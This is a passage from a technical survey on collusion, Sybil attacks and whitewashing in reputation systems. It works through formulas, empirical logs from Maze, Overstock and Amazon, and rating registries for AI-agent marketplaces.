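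Salehi-Abari and White proved their theorems only for partners, but the argument about blocks of ten also applies to colluding witnesses, because FIRE's credibility extension scores them with the same formula. If an accurate report earns +1 and a lie −1, a witness can lie once in every ten reports and return to a credibility of at least 0.8 before each lie. Ten witnesses taking turns to lie at this rate could supply one false report on every target.

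Honest work can also earn trust for a different kind of work. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied platforms that assign tasks to AI agents built on language models and score each agent separately for each skill. When an agent has little record in one skill, the platform borrows evidence from a related skill. With two skills, the score for the target skill is

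(n₁ × o₁ + β × n₂ × o₂) / (n₁ + β × n₂)

where n₁ and o₁ are the number of jobs and the average result in the target skill, n₂ and o₂ are the same for the related skill, and β (unrelated to the β above) is the weight of borrowed evidence. For an agent that has never tried the target skill, n₁ is zero and the score becomes o₂. Both β and the number of jobs cancel out. One perfect scanning job would therefore give a service a perfect score for transcription, however little weight the platform put on borrowed evidence.

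In one of Xia and Wang's tests, such an attacker raised the average loss of competence from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule against borrowing for agents with no direct record limited the attack but did not end it, because a single failed job is enough of a record to allow borrowing. Under the formula with β = 0.1, an agent with one failed transcription job and 100 perfect scanning jobs still scores 10/11, or 0.91. Every rating in this attack is true, so a check on witnesses' honesty would not detect it.

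### Why finding rings is hard

The search for colluders becomes a mathematical problem if each agent is a point and two agents are linked when each praises the other. A ring of ten agents that all praise one another is then a clique of ten. Niknafs and colleagues cite this correspondence when they call the detection of colluders NP-complete. Conversely, any pattern of links could represent mutual praise, so a method that always found the largest such ring quickly would also solve every clique problem quickly.

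A market of 1,000 agents has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten, far too many to check one by one. But the hardness result concerns the worst case, and many real networks may be easier. If no agent has more than ten partners in mutual praise, any ring containing a given agent consists of that agent and some of its partners, which leaves at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check per agent. The whole market then has at most about a million combinations, which a computer can check in seconds.

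A designer can also accept a method that sometimes misses a ring. The clustering method that Niknafs and colleagues proposed is not guaranteed to find every clique, so the hardness result does not apply to it. Its running time is proportional to n²m + n⁴, where n is the number of colluders and m the number of agents. For 50 colluders among 1,000 agents, that expression is about 9 million.

A perfect clique finder would still wrongly flag the four small publishers as a ring and miss colluders that praise each other in a circle. It would also find only part of a ring in which one pair had never traded. More computing power would not fix these errors, because the ratings alone do not show why the agents praise each other.

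### Fake identities and symmetric measures

Some designers try to make rings unprofitable without finding them. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation measure can do this when one party can create as many agents as it likes. A measure is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the agents leaves every position's score unchanged. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if all agents start with equal pre-trust.

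Suppose the transcription service ranks below a rival. Its owner registers enough fake agents to build a complete copy of the network, with a fake agent in the rival's position. Swapping the names of the originals and the copies would leave the pattern of links unchanged, so a symmetric measure has to give the rival and its copy the same score. The owner now controls an agent that ranks as high as the rival, even though no honest agent has praised it.

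*Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem in which the attacker adds only one identity instead of copying the whole network. Both versions show that the attack works in at least one network. They give no estimate of how often it would work in an ordinary market or how much the attacker would gain.

The slides also cover agents that misreport their trust in others, an attack that needs neither fake identities nor accomplices. If a symmetric measure never lowers an agent's rank when that agent gains a supporter, then in some networks an agent can raise its own rank by rating others dishonestly.

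### Measuring trust from the evaluator's position

The theorem about symmetry does not apply to a measure that starts from a particular agent, such as the evaluator. One such measure treats each trust link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. An agent's reputation is its maximum flow, the most that could run through the pipes from the evaluator to that agent.

Suppose the publisher's agent deals with two honest scanning firms, B and D. Both have dealt with an honest transcription service and with C, which is colluding with a bad transcription service. The colluders have also created 100 fake agents.

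| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Publisher to B | 6 |
| Publisher to D | 4 |
| B to the honest service | 4 |
| D to the honest service | 3 |
| B to C | 2 |
| D to C | 1 |
| C to each fake agent | 1,000 |
| Each fake agent to the bad service | 1,000 |

The honest service has a reputation of 7, with 4 units arriving through B and 3 through D. The bad service has a reputation of only 3, despite the enormous numbers behind it. We can prove that it cannot have more by dividing the agents into an honest side (the publisher, B, D and the honest service) and an attacking side (C, the fake agents and the bad service). Everything that reaches the bad service has to cross from the honest side to the attacking side. Only B's link to C and D's link to C cross over, and together they carry 2 + 1 = 3.

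The same argument works in any network. No attacker's reputation can exceed the total trust that honest agents place in the attackers, whatever the attackers claim about each other. The proof does not depend on who owns the attacking agents, so it applies to a ring of separate conspirators as well as to a Sybil attack.

The bound rises with the trust that the attackers earn from agents outside the ring, and a sacrificial witness can earn a lot. If B joins the ring, the links into it are the publisher's link to B and D's link to C, with a total capacity of 7. B can then claim unlimited trust in C, which gives the bad service the same reputation as the honest one. If B also withdraws its trust in the honest service, that service's reputation drops to 3. The publisher gave B a capacity of 6 for good scanning, but the flow calculation treats that capacity as trust in B's recommendations.

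### What the flow bound leaves open

The bound applies to one agent at a time. Each of the 100 fake agents in the example also has a reputation of 3, for a total of 300. If the publisher offers a trial job to anyone with a reputation of 3, the attackers can collect 100 trial jobs. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) calls a Sybil attack strongly beneficial if its profit can grow without limit relative to its cost. The cost is the reputation the attacker would have from honest work alone if all its identities were merged into one agent. In the example, the publisher would assign that merged agent a reputation of 3, so the ratio of profit to cost rises with every new fake agent. Maximum flow therefore allows strongly beneficial attacks.

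The evaluator could calculate a single flow to all the accounts. That flow would still have to cross the same two links, so the 100 fake agents would share a total of 3. Honest agents would share the capacity too, and some might receive less than they deserved. Stannat and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in Netflow, which limits how much trust can pass through each agent. Netflow reduces the effect of Sybil attacks but poorly distinguishes contributors from agents that only take.

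Sven Seuken and David Parkes had earlier published a theorem about measures that reward every reported contribution, ignore unconnected agents and treat agents alike whatever their names. They concluded that an attacker could always obtain work under such a measure without doing any, but in their proof the attacker has already worked for the evaluator. Stannat and colleagues showed that the theorem fails under stricter definitions of cost and profit, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues also proved narrower impossibility results and gave conditions under which an attacker must keep contributing work to keep receiving it. Their paper assumes that some other mechanism ensures honest reports of past transactions.

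Researchers also disagree about whether maximum flow protects an agent's rank. Loiseau lists it as protecting an agent's score but not its rank, while Stannat and colleagues describe it as protecting both. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the publisher trusts firm V at 2 and firm W at 1, and V trusts W at 2. Maximum flow then gives V a reputation of 2 and W a reputation of 3. If V withdraws its trust in W, W's reputation drops to 1 and V, still at 2, overtakes it.

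Loiseau lists PathRank, which ranks agents by the length of their shortest path from the evaluator, as protecting both score and rank. If W is closer to the evaluator than V, the shortest path to W does not run through V, so V cannot lengthen it. The drawback is that a single path decides the result. If one trusted agent recommends a cheat, no number of other customers with bad experiences can increase the cheat's distance from the evaluator.

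*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove) applies maximum flow to online marketplaces, where links come from past successful transactions. Anduin, a reputation system for markets in which AI agents pay for services, also uses the flow bound. Other designs aim to limit damage under different conditions. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that lets honest users deal with each other reliably and limits the harm each malicious user can do. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines the trade-offs in building a reputation system that resists Sybil attacks without a trusted authority, and is designed to tolerate such attacks.

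A limit on the harm per user is weak protection if users can freely create new identities. Flow measures avoid that problem by giving strangers no reputation, but they also give none to honest newcomers whom nobody knows.

### Why newcomers have to bear some distrust

Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that when agents can change names freely, newcomers must face some disadvantage if cooperation is to survive. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, they earn nothing. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but they can't tell a player who has changed names from a real newcomer.

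Players with permanent names can cooperate with everyone except those who have just broken the rules, but a cheat who can change names freely can avoid this punishment by whitewashing, or returning under a new name. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by always cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them.

How often does this have to happen? Let q be the probability that an established player cheats a newcomer, and ignore mistakes for now. In a large population, the average earnings in a round are:

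- 1 − 2q(1 − α) for a newcomer
- 1 + αq for an established player

An established player earns q(2 − α) more per round than a newcomer. An established player that cheats another gains 1 now, then has a probability of 1 − α of still being in the game to pay the dues. Cheating stops being profitable when (1 − α)(2 − α)q = 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, q is 0.58. Newcomers then lose about 0.05 in their first round, while established players earn about 1.06.

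If a fraction α of the players leave each round, the average payoff over all players is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. This is 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.995 when a hundredth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. If players welcomed newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous round, newcomers to a large population would still nearly always face distrust, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

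The proof applies when fewer than 30 per cent of players leave each round. It also assumes that the public record is accurate, and Friedman and Resnick do not examine whether reports are reliable. Players are paired at random, which stops colluders from choosing each other as partners. In a real market, a ring could have its new identities pay their dues to its established members. The money would stay within the ring, and the new identities would soon look respectable.

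Later models reached similar conclusions. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) found that penalising all newcomers did significant harm only when turnover was high. In *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, agents that judged others by reputation could defeat whitewashers only if they seldom cooperated with strangers, which made everyone worse off on average.

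### Charging for names or limiting them

An entry fee makes the dues explicit and lets established players treat newcomers well, but the same fee burdens some players more than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, so membership is worth at most 10 to each of them. The fee lowers a poor player's payoff by its full amount but a rich player's by only a hundredth of it. It must exceed 100 to outweigh a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating once, but a poor player will pay no more than 10. Any single fee therefore either excludes poor players or fails to deter rich ones from cheating.

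Other systems require effort instead of a fee. Traupman describes an approach in which anyone who opens an account must complete a computation or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to exclude software. Friedman and Resnick object that time-consuming registration is wasteful, because the newcomer gives up time that nobody else receives.

One proposal is to use identifiers that each person can obtain only once in each market. An intermediary checks the person's real identity, then uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify a new name without seeing that name. The process is like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature passes through to the letter. The owner can later show the certified name, and the intermediary cannot link it to a person. Players cooperate only with holders of these names, so a cheat cannot start afresh, and full cooperation becomes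 possible again, apart from mistakes.

The intermediary must reliably recognise anyone who applies twice, and, like other identity checks, the scheme does not stop a ring of real conspirators.

### Paying customers for honest reports

An operator can also pay customers for reports in a way that rewards honesty. If the truth about a job eventually becomes public, the operator can check each report against it. Otherwise, the operator has to compare reports with each other. Simply rewarding agreement does not work, because a customer who has a bad experience with a well-regarded service would expect others to praise it and would therefore praise it too.

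The peer-prediction method corrects for those expectations. In Loiseau's example, a service is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality service satisfies 85 per cent of customers and a low-quality one 45 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a satisfied customer should expect another customer to be satisfied with a probability of 71 per cent, and a dissatisfied one should expect 54 per cent. The operator takes the probabilities that a customer's report implies and pays according to how well they predicted the report of another customer, the reference. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment is the logarithm of the probability given to what the reference reported. Adding 1.25 credits to keep every payment positive gives:

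| Customer's report | Reference reports "good" | Reference reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| "Bad" | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Honest reporting is an equilibrium because, if the reference is honest, customers expect to earn more by telling the truth. A satisfied customer expects 0.65 credits for telling the truth and 0.58 for lying, while a dissatisfied one expects 0.56 and 0.49.

But customers can earn more by colluding. If they all report "good" every time, each earns 0.91 credits per report, while honest customers average 0.62. This is also an equilibrium, because a customer who deviates earns only 0.63. Customers who can talk to each other have a clear reason to choose this equilibrium, although Loiseau describes such outcomes as less likely than honest reporting.

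Jurca and Faltings have worked on payments that keep honest reporting profitable despite some collusion. Loiseau's example can show how much collusion an ordinary peer-prediction scheme withstands. If the operator picks references at random from a large pool in which some members always report "good", a dissatisfied customer still earns more by telling the truth as long as these colluders make up less than about 20 per cent of the pool.

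Once colluders exceed about 8 per cent, they earn more as a group than they would by being honest. Between 8 and 20 per cent, each would earn even more by reporting its own bad experiences truthfully while the others kept lying, so the ring has to hold its members to the agreement, perhaps by sharing the money or monitoring their reports.

These calculations assume that everyone knows the probabilities and cares only about the operator's payments. But a service that wants false praise can bribe customers. Lying about a bad job costs a customer only about 0.07 credits in expected payment, so a bribe of 2 credits easily covers the loss. To outweigh that bribe, the operator would have to multiply its payments by 29, bringing the average to about 18 credits per report. If the operator inspected some jobs itself and used its findings as references, colluders could no longer raise each other's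 payments. The bribe would still work unless the operator's payments were large enough.

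## Collusion in the records of file-sharing networks and online shops

The logs of working systems show which kinds of collusion people attempt. One unusually complete log comes from Maze, a file-sharing network that researchers at Peking University built and ran. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) analyses about a month of Maze's records from early 2005, covering more than 161,000 users and 32 million file transfers.

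### How Maze users earned points together

Maze users earned 1.5 points for every megabyte they uploaded. They lost 1 point per megabyte for downloading the first 100 megabytes of a file, and the rate fell in stages to 0.1 points per megabyte beyond 800 megabytes. Users with more points got their downloads sooner, and the top scorers appeared on a list everyone could see. The users had voted for a system that awarded more points for uploading than it deducted for downloading, because they wanted to encourage sharing.

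Every transfer increased the total number of points in the system. Uploading a 3,000-megabyte film earned 4,500 points, and downloading it used 690. Two users who sent each other the same film therefore gained 3,810 points each, even though both already had it. One user earned about 130,000 points by uploading a 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times, while new users started with 4,096.

These transfers really took place, so requiring proof of each one would not have stopped the colluders.

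Some users colluded with themselves by opening extra accounts, using them to download files from their main account, and abandoning them when the starting points ran out. A new account could download the film five times, earning the main account 22,500 points, and still have 646 left. This is a Sybil attack, and it earned points faster than swapping files with a partner. Yang and Zhang, in *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, found that selfish users also turned to whitewashing. Lian and colleagues suggest that some preferred to keep a main account because they would otherwise lose their status and friends list.

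### Four detectors

Lian and colleagues developed four measures of suspicious behaviour, each meant to catch users that the others missed:

| Detector | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | All data sent from one user to another, divided by the amount left after removing repeats | Above 5 on 890 links, above 10 on 148 and above 20 on 27 |
| Pairs | Traffic between two users as a share of everything they uploaded | Above 0.5 for 73 of 28,000 pairs |
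| Throwaway accounts | Number of accounts a user uploaded to, divided by the number of machines they ran on | Usually between 1 and 2, but as high as 7 |
| Concentration | Share of a user's uploads that went to a single machine | Above 0.6 for seven users who had each uploaded more than 50 gigabytes |

The number of colluders depends on how strictly collusion is defined. The 73 pairs contain at most 146 people, fewer than one user in a thousand, while the 890 links could involve about one in ninety. Rings of three or more were rare.

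Other evidence supported many of these results. Suspected partners tended to have similar internet addresses, which suggests they were close together and had a fast connection. The throwaway accounts mostly ran on one machine, downloaded from a single user and disappeared within a day or two. Other detectors had flagged all seven users with concentrated uploads, although one of these users ranked just below the repetition detector's published top six.

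The repetition detector also flagged a user whom the paper calls Ted, because he had sent repeated files to eight others. But their addresses had little in common, and Ted had uploaded 3.8 terabytes, more than anyone else that month. Lian and colleagues concluded that he was probably honest.

### Applying EigenTrust to the Maze logs

They then calculated what scores EigenTrust would have given these users, with Ted as one of ten pre-trusted users. Of the 9,568 users who had uploaded more than 10 gigabytes, 551 scored about a thousand times lower than others who had uploaded similar amounts. Many of the 14 colluders that the detectors had found scored well, although colluders might have been expected to be in this low-scoring group.

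One of them, Larry, had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, 29 of them to accomplices. Ted had downloaded 734 kilobytes from him, less than 1 per cent of Ted's downloads. That transfer raised Larry's score eightfold and moved him from 1,905th place to 334th. Like the colluders in the four-agent example, he needed only a little trust from a reputable user. Such trust was easy to get on Maze, where people chose a source mainly because it had the file they wanted.

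EigenTrust also gave a low score to Wayne, who had served 722 accounts on 614 machines. Most of them belonged to people at his university, which downloaded 5.6 terabytes from the rest of the network and uploaded 172 gigabytes to it. Because outsiders gave the university little trust, Wayne's satisfied users had little trust to pass on to him. The concentration detector correctly distinguished Wayne from the colluders.

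### Friends and shared interests on Overstock

Overstock's auction site combined a marketplace with a social network, so its records show whether buyers and sellers were friends. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Combat Collusion in Reputation Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Li, Shen and Sapra collected 450,000 transaction ratings among more than 200,000 users from September 2008 to September 2010.

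Social distance here is the number of friendship links between two people. As the distance grew from one link to four, users rated each other less often and less favourably. Most transactions with high ratings were between people no more than three links apart. On average, three product categories made up 88 per cent of a user's purchases. Buyers and sellers also tended to share interests, and only 10 per cent of transactions were between people whose interests overlapped by 20 per cent or less.

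From these patterns, Li and colleagues identified four kinds of behaviour as suspicious:

- Socially distant users often give each other high ratings.
- A user often gives high ratings to a close friend who has a poor reputation.
- Users with few common interests often give each other high ratings.
- A user often gives low ratings to someone with very similar interests, who may be a competitor.

The Overstock records show what was usual on the site but do not identify known colluders. The four rules treat certain departures from this usual behavior as signs of collusion. The rule about close friends is the most questionable, because the same records show that friends normally trade often and rate each other well. It relies on the friend's poor reputation to distinguish collusion from loyalty.

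### How much SocialTrust reduces a rating

SocialTrust, the method that Li and colleagues built on these rules, keeps suspicious ratings but gives them less weight. It calculates C, the social closeness of the rater and the target, and S, the overlap in their interests. For two friends, C depends on how many kinds of relationship they have and on how much of the rater's activity involves the target. With the setting used in their experiments, the weight is

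w = e^(−(C − C_avg)² / (2(C_max − C_min)²)) × e^(−(S − S_avg)² / (2(S_max − S_min)²))

where the averages, maximums and minimums cover everyone the rater has rated. The weight falls as the relationship becomes less typical for that rater.

This formula penalises suspicious ratings only mildly. C and C_avg both lie between C_min and C_max, so the difference between them cannot exceed the range. The first factor is therefore at least e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, and so is the second. Even the most suspicious rating keeps at least 37 per cent of its weight, and an accomplice could make up for the reduction by rating about three times as often.

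The formula also fails for an account that rates only one target, as a throwaway account would. The average, maximum and minimum are then equal, so the calculation divides zero by zero.

The simulations nevertheless showed large effects. They had 200 agents, of which 30 were colluders and nine were pre-trusted. This table gives the share of all requests that went to colluders:

| Type of collusion | Colluders' good service | EigenTrust | EigenTrust with SocialTrust |
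|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs praise each other | 20% | 17% | 2% |
| | 60% | 24% | 3% |
| Several agents praise one | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| | 60% | 15% | 2% |
| Several agents praise one, which praises them back | 20% | 19% | 3% |
| | 60% | 21% | 3% |

When seven of the pre-trusted agents joined the colluders, SocialTrust still kept the share between 2 and 4 per cent. In another test, the colluders disguised their social ties and claimed identical interests. Their reputations rose but stayed well below those of other agents, because SocialTrust uses agents' behaviour as well as their profiles.

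The printed formula leaves at least 37 per cent of a rating's weight, so it seems unlikely to produce such large reductions by itself, and the program may have differed from the printed version. The simulated colluders were also easy to recognise because they shared few interests and had three to five kinds of relationship with each other, while other agents had one or two. Li and colleagues did not count false positives, but expect them to be rare because the suspicious patterns are unusual.

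### Frequent raters on Amazon

Most marketplaces have no social network, so Li, Shen and Sapra looked for signs of collusion in the ratings alone in *Collusion Detection in Reputation Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. They collected 2.1 million ratings of 97 booksellers on Amazon from April 2009 to April 2010. Buyers rated a given seller once on average in that time. Using a threshold of 20 ratings, they identified 139 suspicious buyers and 18 suspicious sellers.

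One of these sellers had 21,958 positive ratings and 2,037 negative ones. Two buyers had rated it more than 20 times, one always with five stars and the other always with one. Li and colleagues suspected that the first buyer was the seller's accomplice and the second was a rival.

But the frequent raters cannot account for this seller's good reputation. Only 26 buyers had rated it more than 15 times, and the most ratings reported for any suspected colluder was 55 a year. Even if all 26 had each given it 55 false five-star ratings, removing those ratings would only lower its share of positive ratings from 91.5 to 91.0 per cent.

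Amazon's sellers did not rate buyers, so Li and colleagues looked for mutual praise on Overstock. In a random sample of 500 users, they linked those who had rated each other more than 20 times and found pairs but no closed groups of three. This is weak evidence that larger rings were rare. They reported about 100,000 users in total, so the chance that a random sample of 500 would include all three members of a given ring is about one in eight million. The Maze logs are much stronger evidence for the same conclusion because they cover every user.

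### A rule for catching pairs

Shen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing Collusion Resilience in Reputation Systems*, developed these observations into a detection rule. It flags two agents as colluders if all of the following are true of both:

- The agent's reputation is high enough for others to trust it.
- The other agent rates it often. The Amazon data suggested a threshold of 20 ratings a year.
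- At least 90 per cent of the other agent's ratings of it are positive.
- Less than 30 per cent of everyone else's ratings of it are positive.

The two percentages are the settings used in the simulations. The last condition protects honest partners whose other customers are satisfied. It would also have cleared the Amazon bookseller, since over 90 per cent of its ratings were positive.

Suppose 100 outside customers rate the transcription service, 25 positively and 75 negatively. If each positive rating adds a point and each negative one subtracts one, the service's score is −50. An accomplice that adds 60 positive ratings raises the score to +10. The rule can catch this pair because only 25 per cent of everyone else's ratings are positive, but a third colluder can defeat it.

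Now suppose two accomplices give 30 positive ratings each. The score is still +10, but when the rule is applied to either accomplice, "everyone else" includes the other accomplice. The positive share is then 55 out of 130, or 42 per cent, so neither is flagged. Shen and colleagues focus on pairs because larger groups were rare on Maze, but using this rule would give colluders a reason to form them.

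### Reducing the cost of the search

To apply the full rule, the operator has to go through all of an agent's ratings again for each of its raters. Shen and colleagues reduced this work with a shortcut that uses only an agent's total score, R, its total number of ratings, N, and the number that came from the suspected partner, n. With the thresholds above, the partner remains a suspect if

0.6(N − n) + 2n − N ≥ R ≥ 1.8n − N

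For the service with one accomplice, N is 160, n is 60 and R is 10. The shortcut flags the service because R lies between the limits of −52 and 20. For a market with 1,000 agents, the shortcut needs roughly a thousandth of the computation.

The shortcut can flag agents that the full rule would clear, although Shen and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent. If the partner had given 45 positive ratings out of 60 and the outsiders 40 out of 100, N, n and R would be the same as before, so the shortcut would still flag the service even though neither percentage meets the full rule's conditions.

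Two kinds of pre-processing narrow the search further. One divides an agent's raters into random groups and adds up what each group contributed to the agent's score. If the total is normal, the operator skips the group. Otherwise, the operator keeps dividing it until they find the raters responsible. This method can miss an accomplice if its group includes enough raters who gave low ratings to cancel out its praise. The other method uses k-means to cluster the raters by reputation, rating frequency and the two percentages, then checks only the clusters whose members resemble colluders.

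In simulations with 200 agents, the shortcut needed less computation than EigenTrust, while the full rule needed far more. With pre-processing, the total computation was close to that of the shortcut alone, but slightly more requests went to colluders because pre-processing missed some of them.

The detection results were very good on paper:

| Share of colluders | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
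| 10% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| 30% | 99.3% | 83.3% |

These figures are for the rule combined with EigenTrust, and the figures for PowerTrust, another reputation system, were almost the same. The paper's text gives a precision of only about 90 per cent, which does not match its table. The test was easy because the simulated colluders behaved as the rule describes. They worked in pairs, praised each other constantly and usually gave bad service.

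### Groups of reviewers who never rate each other

Product reviewers do not usually rate one another, so a detector has to look for groups that review the same products. *Detecting, Representing and Querying Collusion in Online Rating Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2012) uses a 2006 Amazon log of more than 7 million ratings of over 500,000 products.

Their method first groups reviewers who have at least three products in common, then merges these groups as long as the members still share three products. The threshold is three because two honest people could easily review the same two products by chance. Each result is a biclique, a set of reviewers and a set of products in which every reviewer has rated every product.

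A biclique is only a candidate for a colluding group, since fans of the same author could also form one. The method therefore calculates four indicators of collusion, including how similar the members' ratings are and how close together in time they posted them. Two more indicators use the number of reviewers and products involved to estimate the possible damage. The method also searches large, apparently innocent groups for smaller colluding ones.

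The indicator for similar ratings can give its highest score to two reviewers who disagree completely, because it uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between a reviewer's ratings and ignores how high they are. If one reviewer gives three products five stars each and another gives them one star each, their similarity is 1, the highest possible value.

Before searching for collusion, Allahbakhsh and colleagues also removed every reviewer with fewer than ten reviews, reasoning that such people could do little harm. That is true of one person, but a seller could open a hundred accounts and post one review from each, and the search would miss them because they had all been removed.

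The log records who rated what and when, but not who was colluding, so any estimate of the method's accuracy on this log depends on someone's judgement of which groups colluded.

### Telling colluders from loyal customers

Lian and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine users' intentions or be certain which accounts belonged to the same person. Li and colleagues also could not confirm that their suspects were colluding. They argue that removing the benefit of suspicious behaviour would still discourage collusion, but this could also penalise honest customers. For example, a school library that bought a book from the same shop every fortnight and always gave the shop five stars would submit 26 ratings a year, enough to pass the threshold.

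Part of the Amazon evidence is also circular. Li and colleagues selected suspects because they had rated a seller unusually often, then listed frequent rating as a trait of colluders. They report a maximum of 55 ratings a year for suspects and 15 for normal buyers, but the threshold for suspicion was 20, so no buyer above it could count as normal.

The Maze evidence is stronger because several independent signs point to the same users. A loyal customer might buy from one shop every fortnight, but few people have reason to download the same DVD image 29 times from someone nearby. Repeated downloads can still be innocent, for example when a user loses files and downloads them again.

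Maze's colluders were also easy to find because the network had no defence against them, so they had no reason to hide. Lian and colleagues note that changing a single bit in a file would evade the repetition detector, and they leave open how users would react once they knew about the detectors. The logs therefore show how people colluded when nobody was looking for them. The most recent log ends in 2010, so the logs cannot show whether the same patterns persist in review fraud today.

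Better tests would need evidence from outside the ratings, such as confessions, messages between accomplices or records of payments for false reviews. Investigators could also hire people who sell reviews and check whether a detector finds the accounts they use. This would confirm some colluders but would not show that the remaining accounts were honest, so researchers would still need a way to measure false positives.

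## Reputation in markets where AI agents pay for services

The Maze, Overstock and Amazon records cover people, while newer ones cover AI agents built on language models, which can now buy services from strangers without a person approving each purchase. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such settings open environments because no central authority governs them. It argues that an organisation whose agents operate there has to rely more on public infrastructure and less on its own controls. For the publisher's agent, that infrastructure includes public ratings and payment records, both of which attackers can fake cheaply.

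### Finding and paying a stranger

Many of these purchases use x402, a payment protocol named after a little-used web status code, 402 "Payment Required". A purchase works like this:

1. The publisher's agent asks a transcription service to process a page.
2. The service replies with the 402 code, its price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for the payment and repeats its request.
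4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the payment to a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) and pays the transaction fee.

Most payments use USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar.

The agent can search for services in the x402 Bazaar, a catalogue that Coinbase operates (unrelated to Post and colleagues' Bazaar). A listing is weak evidence that a service exists. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 25,163 listings in June 2026 that accepted payment on the Base blockchain. These listings used only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Only about half of the web hosts behind the listings replied with a working request for payment.

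### Ratings that almost anyone can write

ERC-8004, also written EIP-8004, is a standard for public registries of AI agents. One registry gives each agent an identity, another stores ratings, and a third is meant to hold independent checks on agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) found no working version of the third registry. It studied the first two on three blockchains, from the launch in January 2026 until 13 May.

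Rating an agent is optional. Any account can submit a number with labels for what it measures, unless the account belongs to the agent's owner or operators. An owner can avoid this rule by opening another account. Reviewers can attach proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. About 99 per cent of ratings had no payment proof or link to a task. On Base, 94 per cent of reviewers had never made the type of payment that x402 uses. Some may have paid in another way or from another account, but the registry does not show that they were ever customers.

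| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

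Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Anduin* to rate providers by payments instead, partly because they consider these ratings too scarce. They cite Xiong and colleagues for a total of fewer than 4,000. But the counts in the table add up to 155,300 ratings from 3,767 reviewers, so they may have mistaken the number of reviewers for the number of ratings. The registry has plenty of ratings, but few are clearly independent.

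Ramji and colleagues also quote a cost of $0.0027 for manipulating a median reputation. That figure applies only to Base, where it is the median fee for submitting one rating. One top rating is enough to raise the median agent's average to 90 out of 100. In general, an agent with n ratings averaging m needs

n × (90 − m) / 10

more ratings of 100, rounded up. A transcription service with two ratings averaging 82 would need two more, at a total cost of about half a cent on Base. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents, depending on the blockchain, need no more than five.

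Lowering a reputation can be just as cheap, because the registry does not limit ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Restricting the scale would prevent this attack, but reviewers would also have to agree on what the numbers mean. Xiong and colleagues found the label "review" on both ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100. A 4 could therefore be high praise or a serious complaint, and a filter that discards outliers might discard honest praise.

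The low attack costs apply to buyers who average all the ratings. The standard warns against this and requires buyers to choose which reviewers to count. Its designers expected separate services to help by assessing reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. Buyers could use FIRE's credibility extension to choose reviewers, but they would learn about a reviewer's credibility only after risking a purchase.

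### Many accounts, few owners

Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source, directly or through other accounts. The flagged reviewers wrote 41 per cent of ratings on Ethereum and more than 90 per cent on the other two blockchains. Some groups gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks more like automated rating than the opinions of separate customers. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

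A shared source of funds does not prove collusion. Ling and colleagues point out that companies supplying wallets for AI agents often fund many customers' accounts from one treasury, which looks the same as one attacker funding many false identities. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing could explain these shifts, but so could an automated service that rates thousands of agents by its own formula. Even then, an evaluator would be wrong to count that service's accounts as independent raters.

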